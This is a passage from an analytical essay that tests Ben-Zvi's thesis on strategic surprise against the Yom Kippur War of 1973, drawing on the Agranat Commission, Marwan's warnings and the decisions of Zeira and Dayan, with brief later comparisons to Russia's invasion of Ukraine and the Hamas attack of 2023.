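Whether the Chinese prisoners count as tactical indicators depends on which attack the Americans were supposed to predict. The prisoners were among the best indicators they had of the November offensive, but were captured in battle, too late to help predict China's entry into the war. If that entry was the attack to predict, Ben-Zvi's argument has to rest on the more ambiguous signs of September and early October. Ben-Zvi calls the case the Chinese intervention, which could mean either attack.

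A first clash seems a reasonable indicator of a larger attack when it reveals something about the forces behind it. A clash that yields ten prisoners who separately describe several divisions meets that standard. The fighting near Dhola was weaker evidence, because both sides claimed the ground and a local fight was likely even if China planned nothing more. Delhi could not have inferred from it that a general offensive was ten days away. But the fighting did contradict the forecast behind the forward policy, which gave Delhi enough reason to reconsider the policy before ordering more evictions.

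## October 1973: why Israeli military intelligence called war unlikely

At 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967. Syria attacked the Golan Heights at the same time. Five Egyptian infantry divisions faced about 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts along the canal. Reservists made up about 80 per cent of the Israeli army, so its defence depended on having time to call them up. The army had planned on more than 48 hours' warning from military intelligence but got nine and a half hours.

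The Agranat Commission (1974), an official inquiry headed by Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, identified Israel's strategic assumption within six months of the war. For the earlier wars, historians have had to piece together the victim's assumption from estimates, telegrams and memoirs. The commission called Israel's assumption "the conception", which had two parts. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, above all at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

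Later writers often use a looser version, as the Brookings commentary *The fog of certainty* does, in which the Arabs would not start a war they could not win. The Commission's wording is more useful for testing Ben-Zvi's thesis because it includes a condition that analysts could watch. They could count the long-range aircraft Egypt received from the Soviet Union, and they did not expect the Arabs to be ready for war until about 1975.

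### A belief taken from Egyptian documents

Much of the conception came from inside the Egyptian government. In 1969 Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of President Gamal Abdel Nasser, offered to spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. He kept his access to secrets after Nasser died in 1970 and Anwar Sadat took over. The former CIA officer Bruce Riedel writes in Brookings' *Enigma* that Marwan supplied the Egyptian army's complete order of battle, its plan of attack, and minutes of Nasser's meetings in the Kremlin.

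Marwan reported that Sadat would attack only if he had Arab partners and could counter Israel's air superiority. Sadat thought he needed long-range fighter-bombers to hit Israeli aircraft on the ground, and Scud missiles to deter Israel from bombing Cairo by threatening Tel Aviv. The journalist Amir Oren, writing for the war's fiftieth anniversary, stresses that the conception was therefore a stolen Egyptian plan rather than speculation by analysts.

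Events also seemed to confirm this assumption. Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, which summarises declassified minutes, records that the chief of staff, David Elazar, thought fear of military failure had kept Egypt from opening fire at the end of 1971. In November 1972 the Mossad reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December, but he drew back. Another alarm in the spring of 1973 passed without an attack.

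Israel had better grounds for thinking war unlikely than Stalin had. Its analysts could read what Egypt's leaders told one another, whereas Stalin inferred what Hitler would do from Germany's defeat in an earlier war.

### The plan that needed no bombers

Sadat stopped waiting for the bombers, probably during 1972. He already had Soviet anti-aircraft missiles near the canal that could reach some way into Sinai. If his army crossed and stayed within their range, Israeli pilots would have to face these missiles to attack it, and Egypt would not need to destroy Israeli aircraft on the ground first. The Egyptians planned to advance about 10 kilometres and hold that ground. Holding some territory for a few days might bring in the superpowers and force Israel to negotiate, so Sadat did not need a military victory.

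Accurate information about the old plan could not reveal this change. Analysts were watching for deliveries of bombers, and they would have seen none whether Sadat was still waiting for them or had decided to attack without them. Israel's error was to keep relying on the rule that Egypt would not attack until it had the bombers. The rule had been right, but it went out of date when Sadat changed his plan, while the bombers were still undelivered.

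The Soviet Union sent some Scud missiles to Egypt in the summer of 1973. Israeli intelligence officers argued over who controlled them before concluding that Egypt probably could not use them yet. Oren calls this conclusion a mistake, but on the eve of the war Marwan told the Mossad that the new surface-to-surface missiles were not operational and would play no part in the attack. The analysts may have been right about the missiles, but Sadat no longer needed them to attack.

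Israel had some evidence of the new plan, though it is unclear how much reached military intelligence. According to Riedel, Marwan told the Mossad after April 1973 that Sadat now thought the missiles gave enough cover for an advance of about five miles. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, later claimed to have reported the change in strategy, but General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, denied this. Moni Chorev (1996), an Israeli colonel, wrote in *Surprise Attack: The Case of the Yom-Kippur War* that Egypt apparently changed its doctrine shortly before October and that Israeli intelligence did not know about the change.

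But the idea of a limited war was familiar in Israel. Avi Shlaim, in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976), notes that Ezer Weizmann, a former air force commander, had argued that Egypt could start a war whenever it liked unless Israel destroyed the missile sites. At a meeting on 1 December 1972, Zamir predicted that Sadat would make "a small war", though he had in mind local incidents, not an attack by five divisions. Two days later Zeira told the government that it would be "an illogical act" for Egypt to open fire. Prime Minister Golda Meir replied, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might".

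### The exercise on the canal

On 1 October 1973 the Egyptian army began a large exercise, code-named Tahrir 41, on the canal. Egyptian newspapers announced that it would end on the 7th. From 29 September to 5 October the Israelis saw many preparations for war on this front, and an exercise could explain nearly all of them.

| Sign | Why an exercise could produce it |
|---|---|
| Egypt calls up reservists and cancels leave | Units need their full strength to train |
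| Ammunition moves to the front | Troops may practise with live rounds |
| The army sets up more field communications | Infantry, armour, artillery and engineers have to train together |
| Bridging equipment stands near the canal | Engineers have to practise a crossing, and the equipment had been there since May |
| Soldiers clear mines near the water | Troops need a safe way to the bank |
| On 5 October Soviet families fly home | No obvious reason |

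An army rehearsing a canal crossing does almost everything an army about to cross does, until it launches its boats. So once analysts had accepted that Egypt was holding an exercise, each further preparation looked like part of it. Egypt also had less to move in October because it had left equipment in place from May.

Most of the Egyptian soldiers also thought they were on an exercise. Declassified testimony reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* shows that at least 93 per cent of the officers did not know on 4 October that they were about to attack. If the Israelis had overheard a typical Egyptian officer that day, he would have confirmed their mistaken belief that it was an exercise.

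The analysts still had reasons to doubt the explanation. They compared Tahrir 41 with earlier exercises, but the Commission found that Egypt and Syria had never before deployed such large forces at the front. The Mossad had also received a report that a war might develop out of a large Egyptian exercise, and anyone who took it seriously could not treat the exercise as evidence of peace. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* translates the Mossad's telegram to Meir's military secretary, which shows that Zamir's side raised this report with Marwan on 5 October and that he confirmed it described the present case.

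Other Israeli officers read the signs differently. Naval intelligence tracked changes in the Egyptian navy and concluded that it was preparing for war. Several intelligence officers in Southern Command, which was responsible for the canal, also thought Egypt was preparing to attack, but the command's chief intelligence officer accepted the conception and disregarded them. The navy and the regional commands had less access than the central research department to Israel's most secret sources, so they relied less on the documents that supported the conception. Their dissent is good evidence that the conception shaped how the department read the signs.

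The Soviet evacuation was the hardest indicator to reconcile with an exercise. According to minutes of a General Staff meeting on 5 October, reported by Israel National News, Zeira said he did not know why 11 Soviet transport aircraft had landed in Egypt and Syria. Israel also intercepted a telephone call in which the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow said the Soviets were evacuating because they expected Egypt and Syria to attack, but military intelligence still considered war unlikely.

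### How long the estimate stayed low

At the meeting of 1 December 1972, Zeira put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal at "close to zero". On 17 September 1973 he told the General Staff that the Arabs could not go to war for the moment because of Israel's air superiority. On 3 October Zeira was ill, so his head of research, Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev, briefed Meir and a few ministers. Shalev told them that Egypt was holding an exercise and that the risk of war was low.

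The wording became stronger as the attack approached. On 5 October the generals acknowledged that the Egyptian and Syrian armies could attack at very short notice. In a transcript quoted in Gross's *Odds of war lower than low*, Zeira nevertheless judged the odds of a coordinated attack "lower than low". His agency also issued a 43-paragraph paper that day, concluding that the Egyptians were conducting an exercise and that the probability of war was low.

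These judgements were logically consistent, since an army may be able to attack without wanting to. But military intelligence based its view that Egypt did not want to attack largely on what it thought Egypt could not do in the air. Reports of growing troop strength at the canal had no bearing on the argument about bombers, so the analysts could accept them all without changing the estimate.

Zeira seems to have been less certain than his wording suggested. *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014), which reproduces a text from the State Archives, describes him and the others at Friday's consultations as less convinced of the assessment and willing to consider that war might break out. The Agranat Commission also found that the intelligence branch began to lose confidence on Friday morning. Ben-Zvi's finding that nobody reassessed fits the first days of October better than it fits Friday,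 though the analysts did not change the estimate to reflect their doubts.

Marwan, the source who had supplied much of the conception, overturned it after a week of watching the canal had failed to do so. He met Zamir in London late on 5 October and put the chance of an attack the next day at 99 per cent, leaving one per cent in case Sadat changed his mind. When Zamir's side asked about the logic of starting a war then, Marwan answered that it made no sense. Meir learned of the warning at 3:50 a.m. on 6 October. The State Archives' anniversary collection, *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*, describes the full telegram as moving the accepted estimates from "low probability" to near certainty. The Commission dates Zeira's own change of mind to early that morning.

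### One agency and an Egyptian deception

Shlaim agrees with the Commission that Israel had ample and accurate information about the enemy's moves, but he gives more weight to how Israel organised its intelligence. Military intelligence alone evaluated the information for the government, a monopoly he says had no parallel among the major Western powers or even the leading Communist ones. The Mossad collected secrets but had no authority to challenge the estimate, and nobody invited Zamir to the meeting on 3 October. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* describes an intelligence officer whose superiors reprimanded him for predicting a Syrian attack just before the war.

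This explains why the doubts of naval intelligence and Southern Command did not reach ministers, but not why the research department was wrong. The United States had several intelligence agencies, and they also failed to foresee the war. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* acknowledges that the agency's analysts expected Arab military weakness to prevent an attack. The analysts did not explore the possibility that Arab leaders might risk losing a war for political ends. The comparison is imperfect because the Americans were not judging independently. James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, recalled an American assumption that the Israelis knew best.

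Shlaim also considers Arab deception. Egypt gave Israel a false explanation for the build-up and hid the true one from nearly all its soldiers. Sadat even refused his air force commander's request to bring home 12 fighter pilots from a course in the Soviet Union, because their return would have been another sign of war. But Israeli analysts had believed for years that Egypt was not ready, so the deception protected an existing belief, which is the easier of the two kinds of deception that Heuer described.

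Deception would explain much more if Marwan had been a double agent, as Zeira later claimed, because Egypt would then have planted the conception itself. Riedel reports that most experts who have examined the evidence reject this claim, as did repeated Mossad investigations. Marwan did say that the attack would come towards evening, four hours later than it did. But Egypt's plans had long favoured 6 p.m., and Egypt and Syria settled on 2 p.m. only on 3 October. The night before the attack, Marwan also revealed its date, the depth of the advance and the number of bridges, which was a lot for a deceiver to reveal.

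### Zeira's part

Uri Bar-Joseph, who attributed Stalin's refusal to act in 1941 to his personality, has made a similar argument about Zeira. He and Rose McDermott write that Zeira had a strong need for certainty and an authoritarian manner that left little room for other views. The Commission had earlier praised Zeira's intellect but criticised his readiness to act as Israel's final arbiter on intelligence.

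The main evidence concerns the "special means", secret listening devices inside Egypt. Zeira told the Commission that they were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. Scholars and former officers say he refused for days to switch them on because he did not expect an attack and feared losing them. When he did, he used them for only a few hours, and they picked up nothing unusual. Israeli leaders relied on the devices for warning and were reassured by the lack of alarming reports. Zeira disputed this account.

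In *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, Gilboa, a former head of the research division, sees no particular lesson in the special means. He is more troubled that a rare and important warning arrived on Friday afternoon, 22 hours before the attack, and had no effect. He blames the entrenched conception and poor contact between the head of intelligence and the chief of staff. In another declassified document, a letter described in The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*, Shalev accuses Zeira of ordering a delay in circulating dramatic intelligence gathered that night.

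Before the war of June 1967, Zeira's predecessor, Aharon Yariv, believed that Egypt was too busy fighting in Yemen to attack Israel and had built up its forces only as a deterrent. *The fog of certainty* describes how he changed his assessment days before the war because of where Egypt had deployed its air force. Yariv headed the same agency, so its structure did not make changing an assessment impossible. But Egypt had moved its army into Sinai openly in 1967, while in 1973 it used an exercise to conceal its preparations.

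Zeira also inherited the belief. He had held the post for only a year, and the Commission found that the research branch's thinking was set before he arrived. Shalev had led the research since 1967. He testified that he was willing to reconsider the conception, but the Commission found that his assessments never departed from it. A more open director might have switched on the devices earlier and reported Friday's doubts to the ministers, but it is less clear that he would have discovered Sadat's new plan.

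### Whether the Commission blamed too much on the conception

Critics complained early that the Commission had spared the politicians. JTA's news analysis *Agranat Report Seen As Whitewash of the Political Establishment* asked whether Meir and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan had a mistaken conception of their own. Oren, drawing on later documents, makes the same complaint. He argues that every government needs working assumptions, and that the Commission left out Meir's diplomacy, including her unwillingness to offer Sadat the withdrawal he wanted.

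Oren's strongest point is that by the last 36 hours before the war, Israel's leaders had set aside the "low probability" estimate and suspected that war might come. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* supports him in part, reporting that Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October despite Zeira's assessment. In Oren's view, the leaders' real mistake was to believe that the regular army could hold off any attack until the reserves arrived.

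This criticism fits the popular story better than it fits the Commission, which named three causes of the intelligence failure: the conception, the misread warnings, and Zeira's promise that he could always give the army enough notice to call up the reserves in an orderly way. The Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. It also criticised Elazar for not recommending at least a partial mobilisation earlier that week. But few people could read its full reasoning. The final report had more than 1,500 pages, and only the introduction became public at the time, according to the IDF Archives' *Agranat Committee*.

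Oren may also underrate how much the estimate mattered on Friday. Suspecting that war might come is different from expecting it, and the Commission found that Israel's leaders began to expect full-scale war only early on Saturday. They believed the regular army could hold, and Zeira's estimate gave them a further reason to wait another day before calling up the reserves.

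## October 1973: leaders who expected the attack and misjudged its strength

Ben-Zvi later changed his account of the October war, which in 1976 he had treated as one of five cases in which a strategic assumption prevailed over the signs of attack. In *Between warning and response*, Ben-Zvi (1990) turned to what happens after a government notices a threat, and in a second article that year he compared Israel in 1973 with India in 1962. He returned to the war in 1995, when Israel declassified a supplementary report of the Agranat Commission that quotes what ministers and generals said before the attack.

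In the 1995 article, Ben-Zvi argued that most Israeli leaders revised their view of Arab intentions as the signs built up, but not their view of what the Arab armies could do. They therefore expected an attack that the regular army could contain, and their response was too small. The main exception was Zeira, who still thought that the Arabs' weakness would keep them from attacking.

In Ben-Zvi's 1976 account, the victims refused to believe that an attack was coming. In his later account, Dayan and others did believe it and gave up the rule that the Arabs would attack only when they were strong enough, but they continued to believe that the Arabs were weak. In both accounts a settled belief survived the evidence against it, but in the later one that belief was about Arab capability.

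Writers on the war disagree about what surprised Israel. The former chief of staff Chaim Bar-Lev thought the Arabs had achieved surprise only in the timing of the attack. Shlaim, in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, replied that its method and place were arguably surprises too. Alex Hybel, in a 1986 book that Ben-Zvi discusses, considered the misjudgement of Arab capabilities a secondary cause, while Ben-Zvi considered it the main one.

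### What Dayan saw on the Golan

Dayan had been predicting war in general terms for months. On 17 April 1973 he told Northern Command that Egypt, Libya and Syria were on a collision course with Israel. On 22 May he told a parliamentary committee that Egypt would rather renew hostilities than accept the status quo. But he gave no date and drew no immediate military conclusions from these forecasts. In Ben-Zvi's terms, he was judging the Arabs' basic intentions, not their immediate ones.

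On 24 September Major General Yitzhak Hoffi, the head of Northern Command, briefed Dayan and the General Staff. He reported that Syria was massing tanks on the border at an unprecedented rate and had deployed anti-aircraft missiles there. He added that Israel had no natural barrier on the Golan and no room to retreat. Dayan asked the staff to assess whether Syria might launch a limited offensive.

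King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel the next evening to see Golda Meir. According to Riedel's account for Brookings, he told her that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would cooperate. Dayan went to the Golan on the 26th.

Ben-Zvi thinks the location of Syria's missiles changed Dayan's mind. Syria had placed its batteries at the front instead of around Damascus, so they could cover the whole Golan and protect an advancing army from Israeli aircraft. Dayan could see no peaceful reason for this, but on 3 October Shalev of military intelligence told ministers that Syria probably feared an Israeli attack, because Israel had shot down 13 Syrian fighters in an air battle on 13 September. Dayan's interpretation was better, because a government afraid of air raids would have good reason to keep its missiles around the capital.

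| | Earlier in 1973 | Early October |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian anti-aircraft batteries at the front | 1 in January (Ben-Zvi) or 2 in May (Brookings) | 31 |
| Syrian tanks deployed forward | About 250 in the spring | 850 |
| Israeli tanks on the Golan | About 70 in late September | 188 |

Israel sent part of the Seventh Armoured Brigade and some heavy artillery to the Golan, laid mines, dug anti-tank ditches and put more men in the forts. On 1 October Dayan told the General Staff that only the Syrian border had both an enemy and Israeli settlements. "If the Syrians get to our settlements, it will be calamitous," he said. The reinforcements were far too few to stop the Syrians at once, but Riedel thinks they saved the Golan.

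Dayan saw tactical indicators and moved tanks because of them, which is good evidence against the 1976 finding that nobody reassessed. But he mainly feared a limited attack to seize a few settlements. The conception ruled out an all-out Syrian attack without Egypt, but not a raid on the settlements, so Dayan could reinforce the Golan without giving up the conception.

The reinforcements also don't prove that Dayan expected even a limited attack. Ben-Zvi writes that Dayan came to see war in the north as virtually certain. In Riedel's account, Dayan agreed with his intelligence officers that Hussein was exaggerating, and still believed war unlikely when he sent the tanks. Dayan's words on 1 October don't settle the question, because he described what a Syrian attack would do without saying how likely one was. With civilians so exposed, even a small risk could have justified sending another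 hundred tanks.

### Thursday evening to Saturday morning

Dayan was slower to change his mind about Egypt. At first he accepted Zeira's view that the Egyptians were holding an exercise. Ben-Zvi dates the change to the evening of Thursday 4 October, when reports of the Soviet evacuation flights came in. Reconnaissance photographs taken that day had already shown an unprecedented build-up along the canal. On Friday morning, at a meeting in the Defence Ministry, Dayan said he thought the Egyptian exercise was a cover for an attack.

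Ben-Zvi concludes that by then every leader except Zeira had dropped the belief that a full-scale war was impossible in 1973. They could have dropped that belief without expecting war the next day, but elsewhere in the article Ben-Zvi describes the leaders as certain of war.

The argument that Israel's leaders were certain of an attack on Friday, 5 October, depends partly on a date that is probably wrong. Ben-Zvi writes that Zamir obtained a conclusive report early that day, and that Meir and Dayan received it the same day. The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned* also dates the warning to the 5th. According to Riedel's fuller account, Marwan sent the Mossad's London station the code word for war at 2:30 a.m. Israeli time on the 5th. Zamir flew to London that morning, met Marwan late in the evening, and telephoned his staff in Israel at 3:40 a.m. on the 6th. This agrees with the archival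 timeline in Mosaic's *Remembering and Understanding the Yom Kippur War* (2014), in which Meir was woken ten minutes after the call. According to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, she received the details of Zamir's full report at 7:30.

Ben-Zvi seems to have merged the code word with the report that followed about a day later. The code word was much weaker evidence than the report, because Marwan had also used it in April and no war came.

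Ben-Zvi uses Zamir's report only as reinforcement, and Dayan's remark on Friday morning does not depend on it. But the wrong date makes Israel's leaders seem certain of war a day earlier than they probably were. The Agranat Commission found that they began to expect full-scale war only early on Saturday. According to the Israel State Archives, the army began calling up the reserves because of Zamir's telegram, which would be odd if its commanders had been sure since Friday. On Wednesday Meir had thanked Shalev for calming her, and later on Friday Zeira told Dayan, "I don't think we are going to war."

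Some evidence also supports Ben-Zvi. *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* describes the leadership's attempts on 5 October to prevent war, and Elazar put the regular army on high alert that day. On balance, Israel's leaders seem to have taken the danger seriously by then without being convinced that war was coming. Ben-Zvi is right that they had moved away from the conception, but he overstates how far.

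### The decisions of 6 October

Saturday morning is a better test of the revised account, because Israel's leaders by then expected an attack within hours. At 8:05 Meir met Dayan, Elazar, Zeira and several ministers. Elazar wanted to mobilise all the combat reserves and bomb Syrian airfields and missile sites before the Arabs attacked. He argued that a first strike would give Israel a "huge advantage and save many lives", according to the minutes described in Ynet's *Morning of Yom Kippur War*.

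Dayan opposed both requests. He proposed a smaller, purely defensive call-up, which Ben-Zvi puts at 100,000 reservists. He said, however, that he would not resign if the others chose full mobilisation. Meir asked what the best possible defence would require and then, less than five hours before the attack, authorised a large-scale call-up. She refused the air strike, and at 10:15 she promised the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating, that Israel would not strike first, "although it would make the situation much easier for us".

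Dayan agreed that a first strike was better militarily, but he thought the political damage to Israel would be too great. He wanted no doubt about who had started the war. He also said that Israel's position had changed since 1967. It now held Sinai and the Golan, and he expected the regular army and the air force to hold both fronts while the reserves assembled. Ben-Zvi argues that this confidence made the military disadvantage of waiting look small, so Dayan accepted it for the sake of Israel's standing abroad.

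The best support for the claim that Israel's leaders misjudged the attack's strength comes from the hours after it began. According to *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War*, they were confident on the first day that the war would soon end in a decisive victory. By then nobody could have doubted Arab intentions, so the leaders' confidence must have come from what they thought of the Arab armies. It did not last long, and at a meeting on the afternoon of 7 October, reported in Ynet's *Dayan to Golda*, Dayan said, "The canal line is lost".

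Elazar's position is harder to fit into Ben-Zvi's account. He was also optimistic about the coming war, and Shmuel Even of INSS faults both men for not seeing that the regular army might struggle to hold out until the reserves came. A low estimate of the Arab armies made Dayan's policy look safe, but Elazar held much the same estimate and still asked for much more than Dayan did, so the estimate cannot explain why they disagreed. They seem to have disagreed because Dayan gave more weight to diplomacy. Tsoref, in *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War*, also treats the refusal to strike first as a sign that Meir's aims in the war were political as well as military.

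Riedel's account also leaves some doubt about what Dayan believed on Saturday morning. He writes that Dayan, briefed just before 6 a.m., told the army not to order a general mobilisation on the basis of Marwan's news. Dayan may have thought a general mobilisation unnecessary, as Ben-Zvi would say, or he may not have fully trusted the warning.

By Saturday it was too late to complete a full mobilisation before the attack, and Dayan knew this. Friday's decision not to call up the reserves was more important. The leaders' misjudgment of Egyptian capability may have affected that decision even though they were unsure whether war was coming, because whether to mobilise depends on how much damage an attack would do as well as on how likely it is. If Dayan and Elazar had thought that the Egyptians could take the canal line in a day, they would probably have called up the reserves even for a moderate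 chance of war. This version of Ben-Zvi's argument does not depend on Zamir's report having arrived on the 5th.

### Why the estimate of Arab strength did not change

Ben-Zvi attributes the difference to how the two kinds of evidence changed. Since 1967, Israel and its neighbours had come to know each other's habits along the ceasefire lines, including where each side normally kept its forces and how large its exercises were. A sudden change in these habits was easy to see, and Israeli leaders took it as a sign of intent.

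An army's capability usually changes slowly, as it receives new weapons, trains crews and alters its plans over several months. Ben-Zvi, drawing on Jervis, argues that each new report differed so little from the accepted picture that analysts could overlook the difference or dismiss it as unimportant, without ever having to compare the old picture with all the changes at once.

Israeli military intelligence monitored and fully reported the new Soviet weapons that reached Egypt in 1973, including mobile SAM-6 anti-aircraft missiles, SAM-7s that infantrymen could fire, and Sagger anti-tank missiles. But the Israeli General Staff relied heavily on Egypt's assessments of its own forces from 1971 and 1972, when the Egyptians doubted that they could absorb modern Soviet weapons or survive even a limited ground operation without enough protection from the air. Sadat's expulsion of some 20,000 Soviet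 advisers in July 1972 seemed to confirm that Egypt was weak. By the spring of 1973 the Egyptian staff had become much more optimistic, and the Israelis missed the change.

The mechanism fits the difference between the two fronts quite well. On the Golan, the Syrian missiles broke an obvious pattern, and Dayan reacted within days. On the canal, the Egyptians used an exercise as cover and had left equipment forward since May, so the change was less visible.

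It doesn't fit the Syrian missiles so well when they are considered as a capability. The number of batteries at the front rose abruptly, from one or two to 31 within months. Dayan understood that they were there to shield a Syrian advance from Israeli aircraft. He could have inferred that the air force would have trouble stopping that advance, but he and the generals still counted on the air force to defend Israel's skies and support the ground troops at the same time. They revised their view of Syria's intentions because of the missiles, but left their view of its strength largely unchanged.

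Something besides the pace of change must therefore have protected the belief. One likely reason is that a photograph can show where a missile battery is, but only combat shows how well its crew can use it. Until the fighting began, the Israelis had to rely on their existing opinion of the crews, which was low after Israel's victory in 1967. Dayan later told the American ambassador that he had felt "utter contempt for the fighting qualities of the Arab armies". Ben-Zvi allows for this too, saying that estimates of capability were tied to cultural and political beliefs about the Arabs. This part of his explanation seems stronger than the part about small steps.

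The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) argues that good warning includes understanding how the enemy means to fight, and that the General Staff and the ministers failed to work this out in the summer of 1973. A correct count of Egypt's missiles would not have been enough without some idea of the limited advance they were meant to protect.

### Warnings that leaders believe

The work of Ariel Levite, who published *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* in 1987, supported Ben-Zvi's complaint that scholars had neglected the response to a warning. Betts (1989) reviewed the book in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy*, and Levite replied in the same journal. Betts had earlier traced surprise mainly to political leaders' disbelief. In a passage Ben-Zvi quotes from the reply, Levite accepts that recognising a threat is hard but warns against the "common fallacy" of blaming every poor response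 on an unwillingness to recognise it. He thought many things influence a government's response, some outside its control and some having little to do with surprise.

The two positions are closer than this contrast suggests. Ben-Zvi names Betts's 1982 book and the 1989 review as exceptions to the general neglect of the response stage. October 1973 also supports both positions. Zeira had plenty of signs but did not believe they meant war, which is the failure Betts described. By Saturday morning Dayan apparently expected war but still thought limited measures would be enough.

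Whether Dayan's mistake counts as surprise depends on the definition. INSS (2025) quotes Levite's, in which a state suddenly realises that it has been acting on a "mistaken threat perception", after failing to predict, to prepare, or both. On this definition Israel's leaders were surprised on 6 October, even though they knew the day of the attack and were wrong about the time by only four hours. The drawback is that almost any army that loses an opening battle would qualify, having misjudged the threat in some way. A useful further test is whether a better estimate would have changed the decision. Here it probably would have, because Elazar had proposed a full mobilisation and a first strike that morning.

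But Israel's defence plan depended on two days' notice, so some of the gap between warning and response was built into it. Wirtz, in *The key to intelligence success*, argues that before a crisis begins, intelligence officers have to connect their work with the people who will act on it, and that a strategy should not depend on warning that intelligence is unlikely to provide. Copple similarly uses 1973 to argue against waiting for unambiguous warning. Zamir's telegram was about as clear as a warning can be, but it came too late for an orderly call-up.

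Ben-Zvi concludes that a state that wants to keep the peace should judge the likelihood of war more by signs of a particular planned attack than by the overall military balance, because an enemy may attack for political, economic or domestic reasons even when the balance is against it. This would have been good advice for Zeira, and it is close to what Ben-Zvi had concluded in 1976.

It would have helped Dayan less, because he had already followed it on the Golan. He misjudged what the attack could achieve, and to judge that correctly he needed to compare the forces that would meet in the first two days. Israel was still the stronger side overall, and the war soon turned in its favour. But at 2 p.m. on 6 October it had one armoured division with 290 tanks behind the canal forts, against a first Egyptian wave of 1,300 tanks and 2,000 guns.

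## Two later tests: Ukraine in 2022 and Israel in 2023

Ben-Zvi drew his 1976 argument from five wars in which he already knew the defender had failed, so those wars were bound to fit it fairly well. Later attacks are a better test because they could not have shaped the argument. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

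Each attack also offers something the original five did not. In 2022 several governments watched the same army and disagreed about what it would do, so observers with different beliefs can be compared. In 2023 the defender already knew about this kind of error. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein notes in *Bringing Politics Back In* that after 1973 Israel set up a special research unit in military intelligence to challenge the consensus. Israel was still surprised in 2023. But people chose to study both cases, like the original five, because an attack came.

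### One Russian army, several estimates

Russia could not hide its preparations. On 18 February 2022 the United States estimated that 169,000 to 190,000 Russian and Russian-backed personnel were in or near Ukraine, and anyone could follow much of the build-up in commercial satellite images. American officials had been warning allies since autumn 2021. They shared their conclusions and some of the intelligence behind them, but held back many of their sources.

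| Government | What it had seen | What it assumed | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and London | The build-up and secret intelligence on Russian planning | Putin would take large risks to control Ukraine | A full invasion was coming and would probably succeed quickly |
| Paris and Berlin | The build-up and part of the American and British intelligence | Putin would not start a war that cost more than it gained | Pressure or a smaller operation was more likely |
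| Kyiv | The build-up, Western warnings and its own intelligence | Occupying Ukraine would take a much larger force | A full invasion was unlikely, and any attack would come mainly in the east |

General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of staff, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right and the French services wrong. The French had thought that conquering Ukraine would be enormously costly and that Russia had other options. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road, so he presumably did not expect it that day.

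It is harder to tell what Ukraine's leaders believed. In late January President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that Western warnings were causing panic, and his defence minister said that Russia had not yet formed a strike force. But Zelensky later said he had feared for the economy if people fled, so his public calm does not prove that he had ruled out an invasion. The government called up reservists and approved a state of emergency only in the last two days before the invasion.

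The doubters were largely right about Russia's capability. The force was too small, and it failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the north by early April. Their mistake was to infer Russia's intentions from its capability. In the form used earlier for Ben-Zvi's cases, they believed that Russia would attack only if it could win with tolerable losses, and that it could not. Both beliefs could be true if the first means that Putin would attack only if he expected such a win, because he apparently did expect an easy victory. Itai Shapira, a former Israeli intelligence officer writing for the Modern War Institute, lists Russia among those surprised by Ukraine's resilience and by Russia's inability to win quickly. An attacker that overrates its army may start a war that a better-informed observer would consider too foolish.

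Washington and London judged Putin's intention correctly but overrated his army. Shapira counts the United States, too, among the surprised. General Scott Berrier, the head of American military intelligence, told Congress in March 2022 that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this was a bad assessment. In 1973 Dayan had also come to expect an attack and misjudged its strength, but he underrated the attacker. The mistake in 2022 mattered because a government that expects a quick defeat has less reason to send heavy weapons beforehand. It may also have made the invasion easier to predict, since an invasion looks more plausible to someone who thinks it will work.

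French and German doubts fit Ben-Zvi's thesis fairly well, because a general belief about when Russia would fight outweighed the evidence of an army on the border. The comparison with Washington supports it less well, because some of the disagreement came from differences in evidence and trust. The Americans had better evidence of Russian planning, and European officials who remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had a reason to distrust conclusions whose sources they could not examine. Washington is also not a clear example of a government giving up a settled belief in peace, since Russia had already invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014.

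### What Israel believed about Hamas

On the morning of 7 October 2023, several thousand fighters crossed from Gaza into southern Israel. They came under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones, according to army findings reported in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. They killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, "was effectively defeated for several hours" (quoted in BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*).

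Stein divides Israel's strategic assumption into two beliefs: that Hamas was deterred from attacking, and that it could not attack on a large scale. Israel had last fought Hamas in May 2021, and its commanders thought they had hurt it badly. When Israel fought a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023, Hamas stayed out both times. Israel had also let money from Qatar into Gaza and given thousands of Gazans permits to work in Israel, so Hamas seemed to have much to lose.

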